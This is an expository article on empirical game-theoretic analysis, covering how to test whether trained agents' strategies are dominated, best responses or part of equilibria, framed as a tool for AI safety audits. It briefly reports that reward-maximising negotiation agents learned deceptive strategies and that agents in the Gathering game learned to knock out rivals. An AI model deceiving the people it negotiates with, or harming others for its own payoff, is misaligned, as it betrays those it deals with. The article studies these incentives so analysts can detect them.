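# Testing whether trained agents' strategies are dominated: empirical game-theoretic analysis

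## What is a dominated strategy, and how is a game built from trained agents?

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write down as equations. Researchers have a set of agents play one another many times in a simulator and record each agent's average earnings in a table. They then analyze the table using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of such work on auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security.

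The method bears on the AI safety question of whether agents that pursue only their own payoff would have a reason to lie in negotiations, or to run other cars off the road. If they would not, a trained agent that has learned to do so is making a kind of mistake, which further training or competition might remove. If they would, the harmful behaviour serves the agent's own interest, and somebody has to change the payoffs, the rules or the agents. Language models already negotiate contracts and procure supplies on people's behalf, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) cites a 2017 study of a bargaining task, Deal-or-No-Deal, in which reward-maximising agents developed deceptive strategies.

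In game theory, a strategy is dominated when another strategy earns more no matter what the other players do, so a player has no reason to use it. This is separate from whether the strategy is dangerous, which here means that playing it harms other players or outsiders, regardless of what it earns.

### The basic terms, on a narrow road

Two self-driving cars meet head-on on a road barely wide enough for both. Each runs one of three trained policies. A policy is a trained agent's complete rule for acting, which here means how to steer and brake in every situation the car's sensors can register. Left keeps the car to its own left, and Right keeps it to its own right. Force drives fast down the middle, so the other car has to swerve onto the verge. The illustrative payoffs below are for the car whose policy labels the row.

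| Row policy | against Left | against Right | against Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Force | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two cars that follow the same convention pass smoothly and earn 4 each. If one follows Left and the other Right, they end up nose to nose and earn nothing. A car using Force always gets through, though roughly. Force is the dangerous policy because people walk on the verge, and the payoffs in the table don't account for them. The two cars are interchangeable, so one table gives the payoffs for both.

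Formally, a game consists of a set of players $N$, a set of strategies $S_i$ for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i$ that gives what player $i$ earns for every combination of choices. A profile $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ is one choice of strategy for every player, and $s_{-i}$ is the choices of everyone except $i$. In the road example, $u_1(\text{Left}, \text{Force}) = 1$.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over $S_i$, and $\Delta(S_i)$ denotes the set of all such distributions. The strategies that $\sigma_i$ plays with positive probability are its support:

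$$\text{supp}(\sigma_i) = \{ s_i \in S_i : \sigma_i(s_i) > 0 \}.$$

A car that tosses a fair coin to choose between Left and Right has the support {Left, Right}. Its payoff is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs for Left and Right, which is 2 against Left, 2 against Right and 1 against Force.

Now for domination. A strategy $s_i$ is strictly dominated if some one other strategy, pure or mixed, earns more against everything the opponents can play:

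$$\exists\, \sigma_i \in \Delta(S_i) \text{ such that } u_i(\sigma_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \text{ for all } s_{-i}.$$

Neither Left nor Right alone dominates Force, because each earns 0 against the other, where Force earns 1. But a fair coin toss between them strictly dominates Force. It earns 2, 2 and 1 against Left, Right and Force, while Force earns 1, 1 and 0.5. An analyst who compared Force with the other policies one at a time would miss this. Any probability of Left between one quarter and three quarters also works. A strategy's dominance margin is the largest advantage that some mixture keeps over it against every opponent choice, which a linear program can compute in bigger tables. Force's margin is 0.5, because every mixture of Left and Right earns exactly 1 against Force, where Force itself earns 0.5.

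The definition requires some one strategy or mixture to beat the dominated strategy against every opponent choice. If Force earned 3 instead of 1 against Left and against Right, with the other payoffs unchanged, each opponent choice would still have an answer that beats Force, because Left earns 4 against Left, Right earns 4 against Right, and both earn more against Force than Force does. But no single mixture can earn more than 3 against both Left and Right, so Force would no longer be dominated. A driver who thinks the other car is equally likely to go Left or Right would expect 2 from Left, 2 from Right and 3 from Force, so uncertainty about the opponent would give a self-interested driver a reason to choose the dangerous strategy.

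Weak dominance relaxes the requirement. A strategy is weakly dominated if some one other strategy never earns less and earns more against at least one opponent choice:

$$u_i(\sigma_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \text{ for all } s_{-i}, \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one } s_{-i}.$$

Whether a strategy is strictly or only weakly dominated can decide a safety verdict. If Force earned 1 instead of 0.5 against itself in the original table, the coin toss would still beat Force against Left and Right but would only tie with it against Force. Force would then be only weakly dominated, and a car that expects to meet Force would lose nothing by playing Force too.

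That last remark uses the idea of a best response, a strategy that earns the most against a given choice or mixture of the opponents:

$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i \in \Delta(S_i)} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. If the coin toss earns more than Force against each action the other car might take, it also earns more on average against any random mix of those actions. So no belief about the other driver makes Force the best choice in the original table.

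A Nash equilibrium is a profile, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every player's strategy in it is a best response to the rest:

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}^*) \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i' \in S_i.$$

The road game has three equilibria: both cars on Left, both on Right, and both tossing a fair coin. Force appears in none of them, which follows from the averaging argument. In the modified table, where Force against Force scores 1, both cars playing Force is a fourth equilibrium. A weakly dominated policy can therefore be stable once everyone plays it.

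Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. It is the most a player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{t \in S_i} \big[ u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \big].$$

Here $t$ stands for any strategy that player $i$ could switch to. The regret of the whole profile is the largest of the players' regrets, and it is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching, the profile is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Empirical work relies heavily on this approximate notion, and the original road table shows why it needs care. When one car plays Left and the other Right, each could gain 4 by switching, so the regret is 4, the highest in the table, but neither policy is dominated. When both cars play Force, each could gain only 0.5, but Force is strictly dominated and dangerous. An analyst who accepted any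 profile with regret up to 0.5 as an approximate equilibrium would accept this one.

All of these conclusions assume that the agents' objective is the quantity in the table. An agent on the same road with a different objective, such as arriving first no matter what, is playing a different game, so the conclusions may not apply to it.

### From a simulator to a table

Nobody can write down the payoff function for two neural networks steering cars toward each other, but it is much easier to build a simulator, run the two networks in it and record the score. Wellman and colleagues motivate empirical game-theoretic analysis this way, arguing that a simulation can handle differing agents, hidden information and complex dynamics that a formula could not, and that the resulting payoff table is still an ordinary game.

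The construction goes as follows. The analyst picks a set of policies and holds them fixed, then treats each one as a single strategy. A driving policy may adjust the wheel hundreds of times in one encounter, but in the table it is one row, as though the car's only decision were which policy to load before setting off. For every profile the analyst runs the simulator $m$ times. Chance in the environment, and in the policies themselves, makes the scores differ from run to run, so the table entry is their average:

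$$\hat{u}_i(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} u_i^{(k)}(s),$$

where $u_i^{(k)}(s)$ is what player $i$ earned in run $k$. The hat marks an estimate.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call the resulting game a meta-game. In poker, its strategies can be whole styles of play, such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive". In another of their tables, each strategy is a different version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The meta-game records only the overall results of play, not the individual moves.

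The survey by Wellman and colleagues includes a small worked case in which a dominated strategy turns up. Three bidders compete in three auctions, held one after another, and the highest bidder in each pays its own bid. A bidder's strategy is to offer a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the items it has already won. The fractions on offer are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The survey's authors simulated every distinct profile 10,000 times, and a bidder's average payoffs came out like this:

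| The other two bidders | bidding 0.3 | bidding 0.5 | bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 earns less than either alternative in every row, so it is strictly dominated by a wide margin. Bidding 0.5 is not dominated, because it does best in the last two rows, but both of those rows contain an opponent who bids 0.7. A bidder who assumes that nobody will play a dominated strategy can remove every row containing a 0.7, and 0.3 beats 0.5 in all three remaining rows. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination. It leaves only 0.3, and all three bidding 0.3 is the game's only equilibrium in pure strategies.

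The evidence for eliminating 0.7 is stronger than the evidence for eliminating 0.5. Eliminating 0.7 relies on gaps of at least 6 points. Eliminating 0.5 requires 0.3 to earn more when both rivals bid 0.5, and there the estimates are 36.9 for 0.3 and 36.8 for 0.5. Both estimates are noisy averages rounded to the nearest tenth, so a gap of 0.1 is weak evidence that 0.3 really earns more.

These tables also grow quickly. With $n$ players and $|S|$ strategies each, there are $|S|^n$ profiles, or 27 in the auction. If the players are interchangeable, only the number playing each strategy matters, so the count falls to $\binom{n + |S| - 1}{n}$, which is 10 for the auction and 6 for the road. Tuyls and colleagues give an example with six players and three strategies, where the table shrinks from 729 entries to 28. Even so, simulating every profile is infeasible when there are many players and many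 strategies.

### Three games, only one of them in the table

It is easy to slide from "Force is dominated in this table" to "Force is dominated". Three different games lie behind those two statements.

The full game includes every policy that agents could play in the environment. For the road, these include policies that stop and wait, policies that flash their lights to negotiate, and a vast number that no one has thought of. Wellman and colleagues call it the base game and write it $\Gamma$. The restricted game, $\Gamma_{\downarrow X}$, limits the full game to a chosen set of policies $X$, with exact payoffs. The road table above is a restricted game, with $X$ = {Left, Right, Force} for each car. The empirical game, $\hat{\Gamma}$, is a restricted game whose payoffs are estimated from simulations. If the road payoffs had come from a simulator, the entry for Left against Force might be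 0.94 or 1.07 instead of 1.

An analyst can only work with the empirical game. More simulation brings it closer to the restricted game, and the remaining error is statistical. But more simulation can't bring the restricted game closer to the full one, because the table omits policies that opponents might play, and including them can change whether a strategy is dominated. Wellman and colleagues add that the simulator may also differ from the situation it represents, since "a simulation model is still a model". If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the payoffs will be wrong however precisely they are estimated.

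### Where the method came from

As far as Wellman and colleagues could establish, the idea of analysing a game over a deliberately limited set of strategies dates to work by Armantier and co-authors in 2000. The earliest game model they know of that was estimated by simulation is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which modelled bidders in an auction that determined whether a supply chain would form and who would belong to it. Walsh then joined an IBM group modelling automated commerce, and in 2002 he published a paper with Rajarshi Das, Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart on pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues credit that paper as the first open argument for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation. The paper also introduced the compact table that lists how many players use each strategy and what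 each earns.

The name came a few years later. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented the approach as a way to connect game theory with simulation. The word "empirical" distinguished it from the usual practice of the time, which was to deduce results from a stylised model. Wellman's group at the University of Michigan had by then applied the approach to the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in which research teams entered trading programs in simulated markets. The teams designed their programs independently, so researchers had to work out afterwards how the programs had affected one another. One such analysis helped to explain why ruinous price-cutting kept recurring in the 2003 supply-chain tournament.

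Those early studies mostly used strategies written by hand. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the method to policies that neural networks had learned, and some of those policies were hostile. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points and only lets a player collect apples alone until the rival returns.

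The agents trained for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how fast apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. They learned to fire often where apples were scarce and absences long, and less often where apples were plentiful or absences short. Leibo and colleagues then classed the policies from the high-abundance, low-conflict settings as cooperative and those from the scarce, high-conflict settings as defecting. To fill in a two-by-two table, they repeatedly drew policies from these two sets, matched them for an episode, and recorded the scores in the corresponding cell until the cell averages settled.

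The table has four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues called the game a social dilemma when $R > P$, $R > S$, $2R > T + S$, and players were tempted to defect by greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both are present, Chicken if only greed is, and a Stag Hunt if only fear is.

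Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed arose because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful rival and take every apple. The fear arose because two aggressive agents tended to take turns knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more than cooperation whichever choice the other player makes, so the harmful strategy dominates the peaceful one. Defection is not strictly dominated in any of the three two-strategy social dilemmas. For cooperation to strictly dominate it, $R$ would have to exceed $T$ and $S$ would have to exceed $P$, and the greed-or-fear condition rules out that combination.

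Each cell is an average over many policies, so the result applies to aggressive policies as a class, and a particular one could still be a poor choice. The policies were also labeled by their training conditions, and measuring how often each one fired would have been a stricter test.

A second game, Wolfpack, had two wolves hunting a single prey, with a larger reward when both were close by at the capture. Its payoff tables included all three kinds of dilemma, and some were Prisoner's Dilemmas like those from Gathering. But when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation was that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, because hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. A payoff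 table doesn't show how hard a strategy is to learn, so it can't establish on its own whether training will produce that strategy.

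## How does one test whether a strategy is dominated, a best response or part of an equilibrium?

Simulated payoffs carry sampling error, but the tests are easier to follow on a table of exact payoffs. For a given strategy, an analyst can ask whether another strategy does better whatever the opponents do, whether any belief about the opponents would make the given strategy a best response, and whether any equilibrium uses it. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, and equilibria contain only best responses, so showing that a strategy is strictly dominated answers all three questions. Showing that no equilibrium uses it is much less conclusive, because the strategy may still be a good choice for a player who expects its opponents to depart from equilibrium.

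### The dominance program

One can check whether a single strategy dominates another by scanning the table, and *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that this takes time proportional to the table's size. On the narrow road, such a scan would not reveal that Force is dominated, because only a mixture of Left and Right dominates it. Mixtures cannot all be checked one by one, since there are infinitely many, but a linear program can search over all of them. It maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and fast algorithms exist for solving it.

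Call the suspect strategy $d$, and let $x_t$ be the probability that a mixture gives to each other strategy $t$. The program is

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t \neq d} x_t\, u_i(t, s_{-i}) - u_i(d, s_{-i}) \ge v \;\text{ for all } s_{-i}, \qquad \sum_{t \ne d} x_t = 1, \quad x_t \ge 0.$$

For each combination of the opponents' choices, one constraint requires the mixture to earn at least $v$ more than the tested strategy. The largest possible $v$ is the dominance margin. For Force, the three constraints are $4x_{\text{Left}} - 1 \ge v$, $4x_{\text{Right}} - 1 \ge v$ and $1 - 0.5 \ge v$. The third limits $v$ to 0.5, and any probability of Left between 3/8 and 5/8 reaches that limit, so Force's margin is 0.5.

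The sum leaves out $d$ itself. Cheng and Wellman (2007), in *Iterated Weaker-than-Weak Dominance*, use the same kind of program with the sign reversed and point out that a strategy compared with itself would always tie. Leaving $d$ out lets the margin go below zero. In the variant of the road where Force earns 3 against Left and against Right, the margin is −1, because the best mixture is still the coin toss and it earns 1 less than Force against both.

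A margin of exactly zero may mean that the strategy is weakly dominated, or only that another strategy in the table has the same payoffs. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give a linear program that separates the cases. It requires the mixture never to earn less than $d$, and maximises the mixture's advantage over $d$, summed across all the opponents' choices. The strategy is weakly dominated exactly when that sum can be positive. If Force earns 1 against itself instead of 0.5, the sum is $(4x_{\text{Left}} - 1) + (4x_{\text{Right}} - 1) + 0 = 2$, so Force is weakly dominated.

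### Beliefs that would justify a strategy

A belief is a probability distribution $q$ over the opponents' choices. The best-response program searches for the belief that is kindest to $d$:

$$\max_{q,\,w}\; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s_{-i}} q(s_{-i})\big[u_i(d, s_{-i}) - u_i(t, s_{-i})\big] \ge w \;\text{ for all } t \ne d, \qquad \sum_{s_{-i}} q(s_{-i}) = 1, \quad q \ge 0.$$

If the optimal $w$ is zero or more, $d$ is a best response to the belief the program finds. In the original road table, the optimum is −0.5. The belief most favorable to Force is certainty that the other car will play Force, and even then Left and Right each earn 0.5 more than Force. In the variant where Force earns 3, the optimum is 1, at a belief split evenly between Left and Right.

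That variant also shows why the analyst has to search over mixed beliefs, since testing against one opponent policy at a time would wrongly discard Force. *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (Pauly, 2018) studies this cruder test as a separate elimination rule.

In both cases the optimal $w$ is the dominance margin with its sign reversed, and this holds in general. To see why, imagine a contest between a challenger, who picks a mixture $x$ of the other strategies, and a defender of $d$, who picks a belief $q$. The challenger's score is the expected advantage over $d$:

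$$A(x, q) = \sum_{t \ne d} \sum_{s_{-i}} x_t\, q(s_{-i}) \big[u_i(t, s_{-i}) - u_i(d, s_{-i})\big].$$

The challenger wants a high score and the defender a low one, so this is a zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who has to commit first:

$$\max_x \min_q A(x, q) = \min_q \max_x A(x, q).$$

On the left, the challenger commits to a mixture first. The defender then does best by picking the single opponent choice where that mixture does worst relative to $d$, so the left side is the dominance margin. On the right, the defender first commits to a belief, and the challenger picks the single strategy that earns the most against it. The right side is therefore the best alternative's lead over $d$, minimized over all beliefs, which equals $-w$ at the optimum of the best-response program.

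If the common value is positive, some mixture beats $d$ everywhere and no belief makes $d$ a best response. If it is zero or negative, no mixture strictly dominates $d$, and the defender's optimal belief makes $d$ a best response. So a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best response. The result goes back to Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). A later note, *Equivalence between best responses and undominated*, extends it from finite sets of strategies to compact ones, such as all bid fractions from 0 to 1.

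When a dangerous strategy is undominated, the second program also produces a belief about the opponents that would justify playing it, and the analyst can judge whether an agent is likely to face such opponents.

With three or more players, the defender in the proof must be allowed to choose any distribution over the opponents' joint choices, including correlated ones. Averaging two beliefs under which the opponents act independently generally produces a correlated belief, so the independent beliefs alone don't form the convex set that the minimax theorem needs. Dean (2017), in *Rationalizability*, a set of lecture slides, attaches this condition to Pearce's theorem, and Dean, in *Homework 1*, gives a game in which it matters. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 has four strategies. The payoffs are player 3's, with the exercise's one unknown payoff set to 6.

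| Player 3 | U and L | U and R | D and L | D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose player 3 believes that the others will play U and L together half the time and D and R together the other half. Strategy 2 then earns 6, strategies 1 and 3 earn 5 each, and strategy 4 earns 4. So strategy 2 is a best response to this belief and can't be strictly dominated. But if players 1 and 2 choose independently, strategy 2 can match the 4 that strategy 4 guarantees only when one of its two paying outcomes is at least about fourteen times as likely as the other. In that case strategy 1 or 3 earns more, so strategy 2 is not a best response to any belief in which players 1 and 2 choose independently.

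Pearce and B. Douglas Bernheim, who separately introduced this line of reasoning in 1984, assumed independence. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* argues that independence suits players in separate rooms if the model includes every device they could use to coordinate, and that correlated beliefs suit players who may coordinate through devices outside the model. Trading agents that watch the same news feed seem closer to the second case. Allowing correlation is also the cautious choice in a safety analysis, because it never rules out a strategy that is a best response to some independent belief.

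### Membership in an equilibrium

A strategy can be a best response to some belief and still not be part of any equilibrium. In the example game below, an intruder can attack one of two doors or stay out, and a guard can watch one door. Each cell gives the intruder's payoff and then the guard's.

| | Guard at door 1 | Guard at door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack door 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Attack door 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
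| Stay out | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Neither attack is dominated, because each is the best choice when the guard is at the other door. But no equilibrium includes an attack. Attacking door 1 is worthwhile only if the guard is at door 2 at least two thirds of the time. Attacking door 2 then earns at most 1, so the intruder never does it. But a guard who faces attacks only on door 1 would always stand there, and the attack would earn nothing. The same argument applies to door 2. In every equilibrium, the intruder stays out and the guard divides its time so that neither door is unguarded more than two thirds of the time. An intruder who misjudges where the guard will be could still have good self-interested reasons to attack.

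Conversely, a weakly dominated strategy can be part of an equilibrium. In the variant of the road example where Force earns 1 against itself, both cars playing Force is an equilibrium. It is fragile, because any chance that the other car will play Left or Right makes the coin toss strictly better than Force.

"Part of an equilibrium" can mean several things, and the difference matters when the strategy is dangerous. If *some* equilibrium uses the strategy, self-interested agents could settle on it. If *every* equilibrium uses it, they can't settle on anything that avoids it, as with defection in the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. If the strategy is absent from the one equilibrium a solver returned, neither conclusion follows. On the original narrow road, a solver could return the equilibrium in which both cars keep right, which gives left probability zero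 even though two of the game's three equilibria use it.

Checking one proposed equilibrium takes little computation because, as Wellman and colleagues explain, it requires only the payoffs of that profile and of the profiles that a single player can reach by deviating. For three identical bidders who all bid 0.3 in the survey's auction, that means comparing the 51.5 each earns with the 44.2 and 28.9 that a lone deviator would earn. Finding all the equilibria takes much more computation. With two players, the analyst can fix a support for each and then solve a linear program, because every strategy in a support has to earn the same and no strategy outside it may earn more. To learn whether some equilibrium uses Force, the analyst tries every pair of supports that includes Force. But if each player has twenty strategies, there are about a million possible supports per player and about a trillion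 pairs. With three or more players, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities, and linear programming no longer solves them.

Some analysts want a grade rather than a yes or no. Jordan and co-authors defined such a measure in 2007, the NE-regret of a strategy, which is what a player loses by using it while everyone else plays their part of a Nash equilibrium $\sigma^*$:

$$\text{NE-regret}_i(s_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(s_i, \sigma^*_{-i}).$$

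At the auction's equilibrium, bidding 0.5 has an NE-regret of 7.3 and bidding 0.7 has one of 22.6. A strategy's NE-regret depends on which equilibrium it is measured against. At the road game's equilibrium where both cars keep left, Force has an NE-regret of 3 and Right has one of 4, so the dangerous and strictly dominated policy ranks above a harmless one that other equilibria use. At the equilibrium where both cars toss a coin, Left and Right have an NE-regret of 0 and Force has one of 1. Wellman and colleagues note that Nash averaging, a ranking method from 2018, amounts to NE-regret measured at the equilibrium with the highest entropy, or most evenly spread probabilities, which in the road game is the coin toss.

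An NE-regret of zero also does not mean that an equilibrium uses the strategy. If the guard stands at door 1 exactly one third of the time, attacking door 1 earns the intruder 2, the same as staying out. But if the intruder did attack there, the guard would change its behaviour.

Solvers usually stop at an approximate equilibrium, where a player may still use a dominated strategy with positive probability. Suppose a player uses a strategy with probability $p$ and its dominance margin is $m > 0$. Moving that probability to the dominating mixture gains at least $pm$, so in an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium $p$ can be at most $\epsilon/m$. Force's margin is 0.5, so a player can use it at most a tenth of the time in a profile with regret 0.05, but can use it always in one with regret 0.5. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar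 bound for strategies eliminated only after several rounds, provided $\epsilon$ is small enough.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser solution concept in which a mediator draws a complete strategy profile at random, and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. The average play of common learning algorithms over time approaches this kind of equilibrium, but even an exact one can consist entirely of dominated strategies. If a solver returns a coarse correlated equilibrium that includes a dangerous strategy, that is no evidence that the strategy serves the agent's interest.

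### Eliminating strategies in rounds

In the auction table, iterated elimination removes 0.7 and then 0.5, and the margins change as strategies are removed. Before any elimination, bidding 0.7 has a margin of 7.9. The mixture that achieves this margin is bidding 0.5 every time, and its lead is smallest when both rivals bid 0.7, where it earns 29.9 against 22.0. Bidding 0.5 initially has a margin of −1.9, and the best-response program finds the belief that makes it a best response. A bidder certain that both rivals will bid 0.7 earns 29.9 from bidding 0.5 and 28.0 from bidding 0.3.

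But under that belief, both rivals use a dominated strategy. Once the analyst deletes 0.7 for all three bidders, bidding 0.3 beats bidding 0.5 by 7.3, 3.8 and 0.1 in the remaining rows. The margin of bidding 0.5 therefore rises from −1.9 to 0.1, just enough to eliminate it.

The outcome depends on the number of bidders. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a version of the auction with five bidders. When the other four all bid 0.3, a bidder earns 39.2 by bidding 0.5 and 37.6 by bidding 0.3. So 0.3 no longer dominates 0.5, and everyone bidding 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium.

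Each round also needs a stronger assumption about the players. Discarding 0.7 requires only that a bidder maximises its own payoff. Discarding 0.5 also requires that the bidder expects its rivals to do so, and a third round would require it to expect that they expect this of others. Game theorists call the strategies that survive every round rationalizable. Both attacks in the door game are rationalizable, which illustrates Pearce's observation that rationalizable profiles need not be Nash equilibria. A neural network trained by trial and error may hold no expectations about its rivals' reasoning, so for trained agents the later rounds rest instead on the assumption that dominated policies die out during learning and the others then adapt.

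Elimination by strict dominance is safe in two respects. The order of deletion makes no difference to what remains, and, as Pauly notes, it never removes a strategy that an equilibrium uses. Weak dominance has neither property. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with the same structure as this one, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
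| D | 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |

L dominates both M and R for the column player, so the analyst may delete either first. Deleting M leaves D weakly dominated by U, while deleting R leaves U weakly dominated by D. If D were a dangerous policy, whether it was eliminated would depend on the order in which the analyst's script deleted the columns.

Eliminating weakly dominated strategies can also delete the outcome that an audit is meant to find. In the variant of the road where Force earns 1 against itself, elimination removes Force and with it the equilibrium in which both cars use Force. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, point out that it can even remove a game's only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If mixed strategies are allowed, at least one equilibrium always remains in a finite table, though it may not be the one that agents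 would reach.

### Eliminating strategies that are nearly dominated

Large tables are slow to solve, and strict dominance may not shrink them much. Cheng and Wellman therefore let the analyst delete a strategy that is only nearly dominated. They call a strategy $d$ $\delta$-dominated if some mixture $\sigma_i$ of the others would beat it everywhere after receiving a bonus of $\delta$:

$$\delta + u_i(\sigma_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(d, s_{-i}) \;\text{ for all } s_{-i}.$$

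A strategy with a negative margin can be deleted if the bonus exceeds the shortfall. The deletion can introduce an error, but an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is still a $(\delta + \epsilon)$-Nash equilibrium of the original. This is because the only additional deviation in the original game is to the deleted strategy, which earns at most $\delta$ more than a mixture that is still available in the smaller game. Over several deletions the errors add up. The order matters here too, because deleting one player's strategy can reduce the bonus needed to delete the other players' strategies and increase the bonus needed to delete that player's own remaining strategies.

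In the variant of the road game where Force earns 3 against Left and Right, Force has a margin of −1, so an analyst willing to accept an error of just over 1 may delete it. In one equilibrium of the smaller game, both cars toss a coin between Left and Right and earn 2 each. In the original game, a car could gain 1 there by switching to Force, which is within the error bound. But the bound doesn't cover equilibria that the deletion removes. The original game has an equilibrium in which each car plays Force with probability two thirds, and Left and Right with probability one sixth each. Every policy then earns 4/3, so neither car gains by deviating. Deleting Force removes this equilibrium, which is the most dangerous in the game.

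Cheng and Wellman tried the method on a two-player version of a travel-shopping game from the Trading Agent Competition. The strategies were 27 variants of Walverine, the University of Michigan's entry, and payoffs came from at least 20 simulations of each profile. Strict dominance eliminated nine variants. A greedy procedure then repeatedly computed the smallest $\delta$ for each remaining strategy and deleted the strategy with the lowest value, until the total $\delta$ reached a limit of 200. This left ten strategies when it deleted them one at a time and two when it deleted them in pairs.

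The two procedures deleted nearly the same strategies in nearly the same order. After eight deletions, the bound was 169 for the first and 78 for the second, a difference due entirely to how the procedures added up the errors. Both bounds were pessimistic. When Cheng and Wellman solved the reduced games and measured how much a player could gain by returning to a deleted strategy, the gain was often zero.

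The loss of equilibria was more serious. Of the 21 symmetric equilibria they had found in the 18-strategy game, all survived the first three deletions, but only two survived all eight. Cheng and Wellman consider this acceptable for someone who wants a few examples of stable behaviour. A few examples are not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether any stable behaviour involves a dangerous strategy. The auditor should use approximate elimination only to find candidates, and never to conclude that a strategy is safe.

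### Which tests are easy to compute

Computer scientists generally call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

| Question about a strategy in a finite table | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does one other strategy dominate it? | Easy: a scan of the table |
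| Does a mixture dominate it, strictly or weakly? | Easy: one linear program |
| Is it a best response to some belief, correlation allowed? | Easy: one linear program |
| What is its NE-regret at a given equilibrium? | Easy: a comparison of payoffs |
| Does it survive iterated strict dominance? | Easy: repeated linear programs |
| Can some order of weak elimination remove it? | NP-complete |
| Does some equilibrium use it? | NP-hard |
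| Does some equilibrium avoid it? | NP-hard |

The entry for weak elimination comes from Conitzer and Sandholm, who proved that it holds even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check.) An earlier paper, *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, found the same contrast between a simple strict notion and complicated weaker ones.

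*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves the last two entries, even for symmetric two-player games. The proof turns a logical formula into a game. Both players choosing a fallback strategy, $f$, is always an equilibrium, so finding that equilibrium does not help determine whether the formula can be satisfied. Other strategies stand for statements that a variable is true or false. The payoffs ensure that another equilibrium exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. In that equilibrium, the players randomise over the statements in the assignment. Deciding whether any equilibrium avoids $f$ is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

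Finding one equilibrium, with no conditions on it, is a different kind of problem because at least one always exists. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) lists it as PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. The paper also lists counting a game's equilibria as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as NP-hard problems.

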